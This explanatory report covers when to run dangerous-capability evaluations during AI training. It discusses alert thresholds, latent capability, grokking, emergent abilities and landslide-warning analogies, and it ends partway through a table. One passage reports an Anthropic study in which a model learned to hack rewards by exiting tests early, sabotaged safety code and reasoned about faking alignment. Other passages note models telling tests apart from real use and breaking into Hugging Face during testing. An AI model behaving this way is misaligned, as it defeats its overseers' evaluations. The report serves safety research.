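# When to test an AI model during training: evaluation schedules and action thresholds when capability builds up unseen

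## What a trigger threshold is and how capability can build up between checks

A trigger threshold is a value, fixed in advance, at which an AI developer must start a test, strengthen its protections or stop training. Developers need such thresholds because a model changes continually during training, but they can examine it closely only occasionally. Between examinations, it may become able to do something dangerous, such as break into company networks or guide a novice through making a pathogen. Someone could then steal the model before its release, or it could do damage on its own. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing in July 2026. In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a smart model with aims its developers did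 not intend would already cause harm during training or internal tests, so testing just before release comes too late.

### A training run and its checkpoints

A training run is the process that produces a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Commercial developers keep most details of their runs private, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes them for its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of a model with 32 billion weights. Pretraining came first, on about 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A much shorter stage, midtraining, used text chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and a third stage prepared the model for long documents. These three stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors. In post-training, which took another nine days, the team trained the model first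 to imitate good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and earns a reward for correct results. The team later continued the RL and released a stronger version.

The late stages of training matter more than their short length suggests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models larger.

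A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one point in training. The developer can test it, or return to it if something goes wrong later. Developers save checkpoints routinely. An experiment with an older Olmo model, reported in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), produced one every 1,000 updates in midtraining and every 200 steps in RL. Suppose a company, Harbour, trains one model for 60 days and saves a checkpoint every hour. By the end it has 1,440 checkpoints but only enough staff to test four of them properly.

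### What a test involves and why it cannot run all the time

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures how close a model is to a level of ability that could enable severe harm. Testers can't let an amateur try to build a bioweapon, for example, so they use stand-in tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's statement of its safety plans, lists four kinds of test. Multiple-choice questions are the simplest, and open questions need a human to grade the answers. In agent tasks, the model receives tools and attempts steps of an actual attack. Human uplift trials measure how far a person gets with a difficult or dangerous task when the model helps. All four also require elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full ability through prompting, tools, more computation per answer or fine-tuning (a little extra training on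 a narrow set of examples).

Shah and colleagues say that evaluations "can't be run constantly in practice" but don't say how long they take. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, of what its members do, gives durations. Comparing a new model with an older one on automated benchmarks takes days. Testing a particular skill that experts believe novices lack and would need for an attack takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, because manual tests, expert review and repeated rounds of elicitation follow the automated part. Simulating a large part of an attack, with some volunteers using the model and others not, takes so many resources that the Forum doubts it is feasible for every model. A two-week test would have taken longer than all of Olmo 3's post-training.

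Money is the smaller obstacle, at least for routine tests. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of one pass over a software-engineering benchmark at several hundred to more than 2,200 dollars, and a team tuning a system pays this again after every change. That is little compared with the hundreds of millions that a leading system costs. Specialist material is more expensive. One testing company told Axios that a properly hard hacking test would require unpublished software flaws, which sell for 50,000 to 100,000 dollars each. For outside testers, time and access are even scarcer. Axios reports that some now get days where they used to get weeks, and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also finds that outsiders often work with limited access, information and time.

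Lightweight checks can run much more often than full evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum describes "leading indicators", light benchmarks that some developers may follow throughout training to spot a model that is improving faster than expected. But no one can yet reliably tell from a gain on such a benchmark how much a model's real-world ability has improved. Daily checks therefore give the developer only weak evidence between the full evaluations, which provide strong evidence but happen a few times per run.

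### The trigger, the alert level and the danger threshold

Harbour worries about hacking. It has a test of 100 hacking tasks, which takes five days to run and interpret. "Trigger threshold" could refer to any of three values in its plan.

An evaluation trigger is the condition that starts an evaluation, such as an amount of compute, a date, a stage of development or a score. Harbour tests its model every 15 days, so reaching the trigger does not indicate that the model is dangerous.

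The danger threshold is the level of capability at which a model could cause severe harm unless stronger safeguards are in place. Nine of the twelve company policies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) contain such levels. They describe what someone could do with the model's help, and turning that into a test score takes judgement. Harbour's experts believe that a model able to solve 60 of the 100 tasks would let an unskilled person shut down a hospital network, but they could be wrong by a good margin. Shah and colleagues warn that such thresholds are often abstract, and that designing a test for them first requires an enormous amount of work on attack scenarios.

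The alert level is a lower test result, set in advance, at which the developer must act because the danger threshold may be near. Harbour sets it at 40. The distance between the alert level and the danger threshold, here 20 tasks, is the safety buffer. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) described lower "buffer thresholds" that prompt action early, so that a developer does not overshoot the dangerous ones. Google's framework has both an "alert threshold" and a "safety buffer", although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that Google does not explain what the buffer is. Some developers measure the buffer in months and others in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data so that models trained by different methods can be compared.

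A buffer is necessary because acting takes time. Suppose that Harbour's model gains one task a day and scores 35 on day 30, which is no cause for alarm. The next test starts on day 45, when the model can solve 50 tasks. Harbour gets the result on day 50 and needs five more days to lock down the weights and restrict its own staff's access. Its response time, from the start of the evaluation until the action takes effect, is therefore ten days. Training continues during that time, so the model reaches 60 on day 55, just as the safeguards are ready. Harbour has no time to spare, even with steady growth and an accurate test.

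### Four ways in which capability accumulates unseen

Latent capability is ability that a model has, or could show after modest further work, but that its current test scores do not reveal. It can grow between tests, be present in the weights without showing up in the score, appear later when people use the model in new ways, or build up over many small updates.

A model's capability can grow faster than expected between tests. If Harbour's model gains two tasks a day after day 30 instead of one, it passes 60 during day 43, before the next test begins. Real training runs have stretches of fast growth. *How2Everything* (2026) gives scores for successive checkpoints of the seven-billion-weight OLMo 2 on a benchmark of everyday how-to instructions. The score rose from 8.8 to 10.4 over the last fifth of pretraining, then reached 22.3 after midtraining and 27.4 after post-training. In the later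 Olmo 3 run, midtraining lasted about a day and a half, so a test every two weeks could easily have missed the whole stage. The OLMo 2 scores make it hard to assume that the pace of one stage carries over into the next, but they do not establish how fast a dangerous ability would grow in a large model, because OLMo 2 is small and writing instructions is a harmless skill.

A test may also miss an ability that the model already has. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures hacking ability by the length of task, in a skilled human's working time, that a model completes with 80% probability. When testers raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the estimate for the best current models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Models run out of tokens first on the longest tasks, which matter most for danger. AISI concludes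 that if the score is still rising at the token limit, the result is only a lower bound. Harbour's score of 35 on day 30 could likewise come from a model that would solve 62 tasks with twenty times the tokens.

More computation does not help on every task. On a benchmark of medical questions, every model that AISI tested levelled off within its usual allowance, and the institute finds the largest gains where a model can check its own work, as in hacking and programming. But a low score can have other causes, so it is poor proof of safety. A benchmark may reveal little about a model that has not yet been fine-tuned, as the Frontier Model Forum notes. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, which, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, could let dangerous capabilities go undetected. The same report finds that benchmark results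 often overstate how useful a system is in practice, so a high score does not prove that a model is dangerous.

Some abilities appear only after testing, when someone invents a better way to use the model. Suppose that Harbour's model finishes training with a score of 38 and is released. Two months later, a customer writes a program that lets it run its own code and correct its mistakes, and the same weights now solve 61 tasks. Testers could have found the hidden 62 on day 30 by allowing more tokens, but on day 60 they could not have used a program that did not yet exist. Shah and colleagues cite a case in which tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques raised performance on a hacking benchmark by up to twenty times. Because scores have a ceiling, a gain that large is possible only from a very low starting score. The case therefore shows that testing a model without such techniques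 can greatly understate its ability, but not how large the effect usually is. Among such techniques, Shah and colleagues worry most about those that work through ordinary customer access, because every user of a released model could then have the new ability at once, before anyone has tested it. Falling prices have a similar effect, since a token allowance that only a rich attacker can afford today may be cheap in a year.

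Small updates can add up to a large change without triggering a full test if the developer compares each version only with the one before it. The Frontier Model Forum reports that models with only incremental improvements often get a lighter assessment, which is sensible while testers are scarce. Suppose that Harbour improves its released model every month, and orders the full test only when a quick benchmark suggests a gain of more than five tasks over the previous version. If each update adds three tasks, eight updates take the model from 38 to 62 without a full test. Had Harbour compared each version with the last one that went through the full test, the second update would have triggered a new test at 44. This example is hypothetical, and small steps also have an advantage. The Forum reports that developers that raise capability in small, planned increments meet fewer surprises.

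### Static and dynamic models

People who work on landslides, metal fatigue and cancer screening use two broad kinds of model to reason about something that builds up unseen. A static model is a rule that uses only the present load or the calendar and carries nothing forward from earlier periods. A dynamic model is a rule that estimates a hidden state, updates the estimate with each gain and loss, and bases action on that estimate. Harbour would handle its four problems as follows.

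| How capability accumulates | With a static model | With a dynamic model |
|---|---|---|
| It grows between two tests | Harbour tests every 15 days, however fast the model is improving. | Harbour projects the last score forward at the recent rate of gain and tests early if the projection nears 40. |
| It is in the weights but not in the score | Harbour takes the score of 35 as the model's ability. | Harbour takes 35 as a low reading of a hidden figure and adds an estimate of the shortfall. |
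| New methods release it later | Harbour relies on the result from day 60 until the calendar calls for another test. | Harbour raises its estimate when a strong new tool appears, even though the weights are the same. |
| It adds up over small updates | Harbour judges each update alone and passes it. | Harbour keeps a running total of the gains and tests when the total is large enough. |

The dynamic model is better in every row on paper, but each of its entries requires a number that Harbour may not have, such as the rate of gain in a stage of training it has never run, or how far its own test falls short. A fixed date needs no such estimate, and outsiders can easily check whether the company kept to it.

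With either model, the schedule has to specify what triggers a test, how wide the safety buffer is and what happens after an alarm. These choices depend on one another. Harbour could use a narrower buffer if it had the staff to test every five days. If its safeguards took 20 days to put in place instead of five, an alert level of 40 would be too high unless the company were willing to halt training as soon as the alarm came.

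## Find out how capability grows during a training run

Harbour had its safeguards ready just in time because its model improved steadily, by one task a day. The same schedule can fail if a model's growth is uneven, so a developer needs to know whether capability tends to rise steadily, jump, or build up without tests detecting it. Most of the basic experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and used either tiny networks or language models that are now old. They show which kinds of growth can happen and why, but Harbour can't use them to predict how fast its own model will improve.

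### Loss falls smoothly, but single abilities may not

Loss does improve steadily. It measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and training works by reducing it. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, note that loss has followed a regular curve across more than seven orders of magnitude of scale, measured in computation or number of weights. Developers can therefore forecast a large model's loss quite well from the losses of small ones. But loss is an average over all kinds of text, and very little of that text involves hacking, so a model could get much better at hacking while its loss barely changed.

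Loss is also useful for comparing models. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested checkpoints of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights and found that models of different sizes scored about the same at the same loss. A checkpoint from the middle of a large model's pretraining therefore resembles a smaller model that has finished pretraining. Much of the evidence on sudden gains compares finished models of different sizes, while a test schedule covers one model as it trains. The finding lets Harbour apply that evidence to pretraining, but not to post-training, which the experiment did not cover.

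### Grokking

The clearest case of a sudden gain within one run comes from arithmetic. Power, Burda and colleagues (*Grokking*, 2022) trained networks with about 400,000 weights to fill in tables of results. One table covered division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round after 96 as hours do on a clock. Every number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could not use its digits. The network trained on half of the table and then had to work out the rest.

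The network got nearly all of the half of the examples used for training right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it made almost no progress until about step 100,000 and came close to a perfect score only near step 1,000,000. The team called this delayed improvement "grokking". A tester who checked the network at step 50,000 would have concluded that it had memorised its examples and had not learned to divide.

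The length of the delay depends on the data and the training settings. On another table, when the network trained on only 25 to 30% of the entries, removing one percentage point of the entries lengthened the typical delay by 40 to 50%. At that rate, removing five points would make the delay five to eight times as long. With more data, results on seen and unseen entries stayed closer together. The million-step example is also extreme, because the team left out weight decay, a common setting that keeps pushing weights towards zero and helped these networks generalise.

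Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found out what happens inside a network during the wait. They trained a one-layer network to add numbers modulo 113, then worked out how the finished network did it. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle, so it can add two numbers by adding two rotations. It then compares the result with every possible answer and picks the best match. For inputs a and b and a candidate answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct sum. It does this at five values of w, the "key frequencies", and adds up the results, so that only the right answer scores highly on all of them. Removing any one of the five made the network perform much worse, while removing all the other frequencies made it perform slightly better.

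Once Nanda and colleagues knew the mechanism, they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They built two progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly before a jump in performance and have a causal link to it. For "restricted loss", they kept only the five key frequencies in a checkpoint's output and measured its errors. If these errors fall, the circular method is taking shape. For "excluded loss", they removed the five frequencies and measured errors on the training examples. If these errors rise, the network has begun to rely on the circular method even for answers it had memorised.

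| Epochs (passes through the training data) | What happens in the network | Accuracy on unseen sums | Progress measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training examples. | Low | Excluded loss falls and restricted loss stays high. |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The circular method forms. | Still low | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall. |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Weight decay clears away the memorised answers. | Jumps to nearly 100% | Excluded loss levels off and restricted loss keeps falling. |

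Accuracy jumped last, after the network had formed the method that produced the jump. An ordinary test would have shown no sign of the growing ability for 8,000 epochs, more than half of the training time up to the end of the cleanup.

A measure like this would be ideal for Harbour, but it can't yet build one. Nanda and colleagues could track the five frequencies only because they had already found them in the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes this as the usual procedure, and still names grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated this kind of measure most completely. Harbour has no finished network to study in the middle of a run. It might derive a measure from its previous model instead, but that would work only if the new model learned to hack in the same way. Nanda and colleagues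 also point out that their analysis took a lot of manual work, applies to one small task, and could not have predicted when the jump would come.

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. They attribute it to a mismatch in how training and test errors depend on the overall size of the weights. Long delays therefore depend on the training conditions. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough data, errors on seen and unseen examples fell together, although the fall was still sharp. Pretraining on trillions of tokens is probably closer to that case. Post-training often uses far fewer examples and may repeat them, so a long delay seems more plausible there, but none of these experiments tested this in a large model.

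### The dispute over emergent abilities

The debate about sudden capability growth in large language models began with comparisons between models of different sizes. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. They collected dozens of examples. On three-digit addition and similar sums, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero up to the model with 13 billion weights, trained with about 2 × 10²² operations, which did clearly better. Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as much computation to show the same improvement. Even a well-documented jump in one family of models is therefore a poor guide to when another family will improve.

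A long flat stretch in scores is also weak evidence of a permanent limit. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a similar overall design but used about eight times as much training computation, later beat chance on the same benchmark.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many such jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a model must produce a five-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right. A model that improves from two correct digits to four still scores zero. If p is the chance of getting one digit right and the digits are independent, the chance of getting all five right is p⁵. Even if p rises smoothly throughout training, p⁵ stays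 near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply.

They tested this first by counting wrong digits in GPT-3's sums instead of requiring a perfect answer, and the improvement became gradual. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. In a large collection of benchmarks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. The team also created new "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks by counting success only when a network classified several images in a row correctly.

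Gaps between the models also make growth look more sudden. The two largest GPT-3 models had 13 billion and 175 billion weights, and the larger one used over ten times as much computation. A steady rise between them would look like a leap on a graph with no points in between. Harbour has the same problem when it tests four of 1,440 checkpoints.

The scoring explanation does not cover every case, and Schaeffer and colleagues say they have not ruled out real emergence. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that loss on several tasks improved while the scores stayed flat, but they could not tell from this when the scores would start to improve. Snell and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, and still found that improvement began abruptly on two standard benchmarks. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*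 likewise finds that smoother measures remove some jumps but not others. In some experiments, for instance, models that differ only in their random starting point split into one group that has an ability and another that lacks it. A smooth average over many such models would hide this split.

A mathematical objection comes from *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024), which describes a retrieval task that a network cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, however the task is scored. The number of layers normally stays fixed during training, so this kind of jump would appear between one model and its larger successor and would not explain a leap in the middle of a run. It still gives Harbour a reason not to rely on its previous model's growth curve.

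### Why a jump in the score can be a jump in danger

A jump caused by scoring can still be dangerous. For example, if an attack has ten independent steps, such as getting into a network, finding a password and reaching the controls, and one failure ruins the whole attempt, the chance of success is the chance per step raised to the tenth power.

| Success rate per step | Success rate for all ten steps |
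|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

When the model's success rate per step rises from 0.50 to 0.70, it remains almost useless for the attack. A smaller rise, from 0.80 to 0.95, increases the chance of a successful attack from 11% to 60%. An attack that gets nine steps right and then stops does the victim no harm, so in this case the strict score matches the danger better than the smooth score per step, which could mislead. Snell and colleagues similarly note that the measure of most practical interest may itself be all-or-nothing.

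Suppose that each of Harbour's 100 hacking tasks has ten such steps, and that the model succeeds at 80% of steps on day 30 and improves by a steady one percentage point a day. It would score about 11 on the day 30 test and about 60, the danger threshold, on the next test on day 45. It would pass the alert level of 40 around day 41, so the safety buffer of 20 tasks would last about four days, while Harbour needs ten days to respond.

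Actual attacks do not follow this formula exactly. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that independence is a simplification, and some steps will be much harder than others. Attackers can also often try again. If the model can retry each failed step once, a success rate of 0.80 per step becomes 0.96, and the chance of completing all ten steps rises from 11% to 66%. The steep part of the curve therefore comes earlier. If a failed step alerts the defender, the calculation without retries is more accurate.

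Harbour should record both scores, because the score for whole tasks shows how dangerous the model is now, and the success rate per step gives earlier warning that a steep rise is coming. Harbour's test has only 100 tasks, so a model with a success rate of 0.60 per step would fail all of them more than half of the time, and its score would then look the same as a far weaker model's. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend smooth measures for forecasting, and a lot of test data for anyone who prefers strict ones.

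### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not show

Better scoring doesn't help if the model never displays the ability in the test. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) showed how this can happen in a small image generator. They trained it on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked it for small blue circles, which it had never seen. To produce them, it had to treat size and colour as separate properties and combine them in a new way.

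The team tested checkpoints from five training runs with three methods. In the first, they gave the usual instruction for a small blue circle. In the second, they added or subtracted the part of the network's internal signals that represented a property such as blue. In the third, which they called overprompting, they asked for a stronger blue than normal. With the usual instruction, some runs began to produce the right pictures reliably after about 8,000 steps, and others never did. The other two methods worked in all five runs from about step 6,000.

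Before that point, no method worked. The ability therefore seems to have arrived quite suddenly, at nearly the same moment in every run, but the runs differed in how long it took before the ordinary instruction could trigger it. To check this, the researchers took the part of the network that processes instructions, as it was at the end of a successful run, and put it into earlier checkpoints. The modified checkpoints produced the right pictures from about the time when the special methods had begun to work, so the rest of the network already had the ability by then and only the link between the instruction and the ability was missing.

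The delay was longer when the training instructions were incomplete. In a version with triangles and circles, the team hid the colour word in half of the instructions for red triangles, then asked the model for blue triangles. Exaggerated instructions worked after about 1,000 steps, but ordinary instructions still failed in three of five runs after 2,000. With photographs of faces, the model had not learned to follow a request for a woman in a hat after two million steps, although changing its internal signals could produce such an image much earlier.

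This pattern differs from grokking. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the internal mechanism formed gradually, even though the score jumped. Park and colleagues found that the inside of the network also changed suddenly, and that normal use revealed the change only after a delay. Neither the loss nor ordinary accuracy showed when this change happened. Most of their data were simple artificial pictures, and they ask for further work on realistic data. Language models also take a far wider range of instructions, and a tester can reword a request in many ways. The result is best read as proof that such a delay can occur, not as evidence that abilities stay hidden in language models for a third of their training.

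Of the two special methods, the exaggerated instruction is more worrying for a developer because an ordinary customer could type one, whereas changing internal signals requires access to the model's weights.

### Predicting a jump by fine-tuning

When a model scores no better than chance, Harbour would like to know whether it is close to improving. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning can help answer this. A model fine-tuned on a task starts to beat chance earlier in pretraining than one given only a few examples in its prompt, and more fine-tuning data moves that point earlier still. They fine-tuned weak checkpoints on smaller and smaller amounts of data to trace how the point moved and estimate where it would lie without fine-tuning.

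They described each curve with a formula: score = B + A × max(E − L, 0). L is the checkpoint's loss, B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which improvement begins, and A is the speed of improvement. The score stays at B until L falls below E, then rises in a straight line as L keeps falling. A second formula gives E for any number of fine-tuning examples D: E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C, where they fit k, α and C to their results. To predict results with an ordinary prompt, they set D to the few examples it contains.

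The team made their predictions from checkpoints of a model with 3 billion weights, which scored essentially no better than chance on any of the four benchmarks, and checked them against models with 7 and 13 billion weights. All the main predictions were within 0.1 units of loss of the correct point. The team then left out the later checkpoints to see how early the method would still work. The lead below is the computation used for the first model that beat chance, divided by the computation used for the strongest model in the prediction.

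| Benchmark | What it tests | Lead in training computation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions from many subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

If Harbour used the same amount of computation every day of a 60-day pretraining run, a fourfold lead would let it foresee on day 15 an ability due on day 60, and a twofold lead would let it do so on day 30. For an ability due on day 20, the warnings would come on days 5 and 10, so the lead in days is much shorter early in the run. These estimates are optimistic because they assume the method works as well on hacking as on exam questions.

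There are good reasons to doubt that it would. The predictions were more reliable at some distances than at others, and on the mathematics benchmark one failed between two that succeeded. A small error in loss can also mean a large difference in computation. When the team applied the method to a hard programming benchmark with Meta's LLaMA 2 models, a gap of 0.15 units of loss corresponded to growing the model from 70 billion weights to about 325 billion. No one could check that forecast, because Meta had not trained such a model. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning on one task may be less effective for agents, which must combine many skills, and that models trained by other methods may not follow the same law. Their formula predicts when improvement starts, but not how fast the danger grows after that.

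The fine-tuned score is useful even if the forecast fails. Some of the most informative experiments needed only a few hundred examples, which a thief with a copy of the weights could probably collect. If a checkpoint can hack after that much fine-tuning, Harbour already has a dangerous model, even if ordinary prompting doesn't reveal it. Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning brings out an existing ability or speeds up the learning of a new one, but the distinction matters little for guarding the weights.

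### Sudden changes during reinforcement learning

All the checkpoints in that experiment came from pretraining. In RL, a model may at first almost never succeed at a hard task, so it has little to learn from. Once it finds a strategy that earns a reward, training reinforces it and the model uses it more often. This feedback could make capability rise steeply.

Older experiments offer some support. Nanda and colleagues cite research in which AlphaZero, a system that learned chess by RL, picked up many human chess concepts between steps 10,000 and 30,000 and rediscovered much of human opening theory between steps 25,000 and 60,000. They also cite a case in which making a model only 30% larger led to sudden reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task as intended). *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes recent reasoning models shifting during RL from carrying out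 procedures to planning a strategy.

The most relevant evidence from a commercial company's own training tasks concerns reward hacking. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through extra training documents or in its prompt. One trick was to end a program early so that all its tests appeared to pass. The researchers then used RL to train the model on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training where they knew such cheating was possible.

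The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At the same point in training, its scores on tests of other bad behaviour rose sharply, although no one had trained it to behave badly in those tests. When the researchers gave it work on a safety project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. In 50% of its responses to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be well behaved. Later safety training with ordinary chat conversations made it behave well in chat, but the bad behaviour persisted when it worked as an agent.

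The experiment measured what the model tended to do and did not show a leap in what it was able to do. The researchers had also made cheating more likely by describing the tricks and choosing tasks vulnerable to them, so the numbers don't estimate how often this happens in normal training. The timing still matters for a testing schedule, because several kinds of behaviour changed together, within one stage of training, when the model discovered a single strategy. Thorough tests just before that point would have given accurate results that were soon out of date. After the safety training, a test that used only chat would have found nothing wrong.

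### Growth patterns that a schedule must survive

Harbour can check its plan against each kind of growth before the run begins. It still tests every 15 days and needs 10 days to respond. The cases below are invented, but their mechanisms are based on the research above and on the sharp gains in OLMo 2's scores after midtraining.

| Growth pattern | Model reaches the danger threshold | Test that raises the alarm | Safeguards ready |
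|---|---|---|---|
| One task more per day | Day 55 | Day 45 | Day 55, just in time |
| Ten-step tasks, with one point more per step each day | Day 45 | Day 45 | Day 55, ten days late |
| A burst during a short stage that starts after the third test | Day 47 | Day 60 | Day 70, 23 days late |
| Ability present on day 30, but visible to ordinary prompts only from day 40 | Day 30 | Day 45 | Day 55, 25 days late |
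| Ability present on day 30 and never visible to ordinary prompts | Day 30 | None | Never |

The plan works only for the steadiest pattern of growth. It needs to work at least for ten-step tasks as well, because ordinary progress on each step is enough to produce their growth pattern, and dangerous tasks often have many steps. Short bursts deserve nearly as much attention, since developers know in advance when midtraining or RL will start and can expect the rate of growth to change then. A delay like the one in the first grokking experiment, where success on new problems took about a thousand times as long as memorisation, is a less plausible basis for planning a large pretraining run.

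Testing more often would help with the ten-step tasks and the burst. It would help much less with an ability that ordinary prompts reveal late, and not at all with one that they never reveal. Harbour could run the same prompts every day and get the same reassuring score. To find such an ability, it would have to change the test, for example by fine-tuning the checkpoint first, which makes each test slower and more expensive.

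## Compare static and dynamic models of accumulation in other fields

Landslide forecasters, aircraft engineers and doctors who screen for cancer all began with static rules and later added dynamic ones, which track a hidden state. Records from landslides and aircraft show that dynamic rules often do better than static ones, though by less than the theory behind them predicts, and that in some conditions they do no better.

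### Rainfall thresholds for landslides

A shallow landslide starts when rain soaks a thin layer of soil on a steep slope. While the soil is only damp, suction in the water between the grains helps hold it together. More water weakens the suction, and the slope gives way when the soil is too weak to resist the pull of gravity.

*Integrating hydrologic information into the next generation of landslide early warning systems* (Mirus, Bogaard and colleagues, 2025) points out that most warning systems nevertheless rely on rainfall alone. Nel Caine published the classic rule in 1980: I = 14.82 × D^−0.39, where D is the length of the storm in hours and I is its average intensity in millimetres per hour. A 10-hour storm reaches the threshold at about 6 mm per hour, or 60 mm in total, and a 100-hour storm at about 2.5 mm per hour, or 246 mm in total.

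The constants vary widely between places. *A rainfall intensity-duration threshold for landslides in a humid-tropical environment, Puerto Rico* gives I = 91.46 × D^−0.82, so the threshold for a 10-hour storm is 138 mm, more than twice Caine's figure. The paper uses data from 256 storms between 1959 and 1991, 41 of which each set off tens to hundreds of landslides. The threshold follows the lower edge of those 41 storms, so missed landslides are rare, but any number of harmless storms could lie above it and cause false alarms.

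Bogaard and Greco (2018), in *Hydrological perspectives on precipitation intensity-duration thresholds for landslide initiation*, argue that rainfall intensity-duration thresholds confuse a landslide's trigger, the last burst of rain, with its cause, the water already stored in the slope. Some published thresholds are below 10 mm of rain, which can hardly start a landslide unless the ground is nearly saturated. Others exceed 1,000 mm or cover more than a month. Average intensity means little over such a long period, because the early rain probably filled the slope and a short downpour near the end triggered the landslide.

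They also compare the thresholds with ordinary rainfall statistics. When duration increases tenfold, the total rain in a once-in-ten-years storm roughly doubles, while the total that Caine's rule requires for a landslide quadruples. Taken literally, the rule implies that the longer a storm lasts, the rarer it must be to cause a landslide, yet landslides are usually more frequent in long wet spells.

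### Keeping account of the water in the soil

The simplest dynamic rule is an index of past rain: today's index = k × yesterday's index + today's rain. The constant k, between 0 and 1, is the share of yesterday's index that carries over to today. Factories use a similar running score in some control charts to detect a drifting machine. Suppose k is 0.8, so the index halves about every three days in dry weather, and a town raises the alarm when the index reaches 100 mm. The index and Caine's rule can then lead to opposite decisions.

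| Storm | Average intensity | Caine's rule | Index after the storm | Index rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 mm in 10 hours on dry ground | 7 mm per hour | Alarm | 70 mm | No alarm |
| 40 mm in 10 hours, after ten days with 20 mm each | 4 mm per hour | No alarm | 111 mm | Alarm |

Caine's rule would still fail in the second case if we treated the whole wet spell as one 250-hour storm. The average would be about 1 mm per hour, below the threshold of 1.7 mm per hour for that duration.

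Bogaard and Greco see limited value in an index like this, since it contains only rainfall data, while the slope's actual loss of water depends on drainage, plants and weather. They propose "hydro-meteorological" thresholds, which pair the current storm's rainfall with a separate measure of how wet the slope was beforehand. That measure could be soil moisture, groundwater or the water stored in a whole river basin, depending on how the local slopes work.

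Roman Quintero, Marino and colleagues (2025), in *Large-scale assessment of rainfall-induced landslide hazard based on hydrometeorological information*, built such a rule for 80 square kilometres of mountainside near Naples, where loose volcanic soil lies on limestone. Their threshold is H = 1,502.54 − 3,467.71 × θ, where H is the storm's total rain in millimetres and θ is the share of the soil's volume that is water just before the storm. It takes 254 mm of rain to raise the alarm when θ is 0.36, 115 mm when it is 0.40, and only 46 mm when it is 0.42.

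The steep slope of that line is also a weakness. The team estimated the typical error in measuring θ across the area at 0.02, and an error of that size moves the threshold by 69 mm of rain. A small error in estimating the hidden state can therefore shift the threshold by as much rain as a large storm brings.

### How the landslide rules performed

Real landslides are too rare for the rules to be compared with confidence, so Roman Quintero and colleagues first simulated 500 years of artificial rain on a single slope. The simulation produced 26,363 storms and 20 landslides. They then added random errors to represent differences between slopes and imprecise measurements over the whole area. Finally, they applied the rules to the real record from 1999 to 2020, which contains 862 storms and 10 landslides.

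| Test | Rule | Missed landslides | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulated slope, 500 years | Rain only | 0 | 452 |
| | Rain and soil moisture | 0 | 96 |
| | Rain, soil moisture and groundwater | 0 | 18 |
| Simulated area with errors, 500 years | Rain only | 34 | 5,362 |
| | Rain and soil moisture | 16 | 3,962 |
| | Rain, soil moisture and groundwater | 11 | 3,406 |
| Actual record, 1999 to 2020 | Rain only | 3 of 10 | 235 |
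| | Rain and soil moisture | 3 of 10 | 143 |

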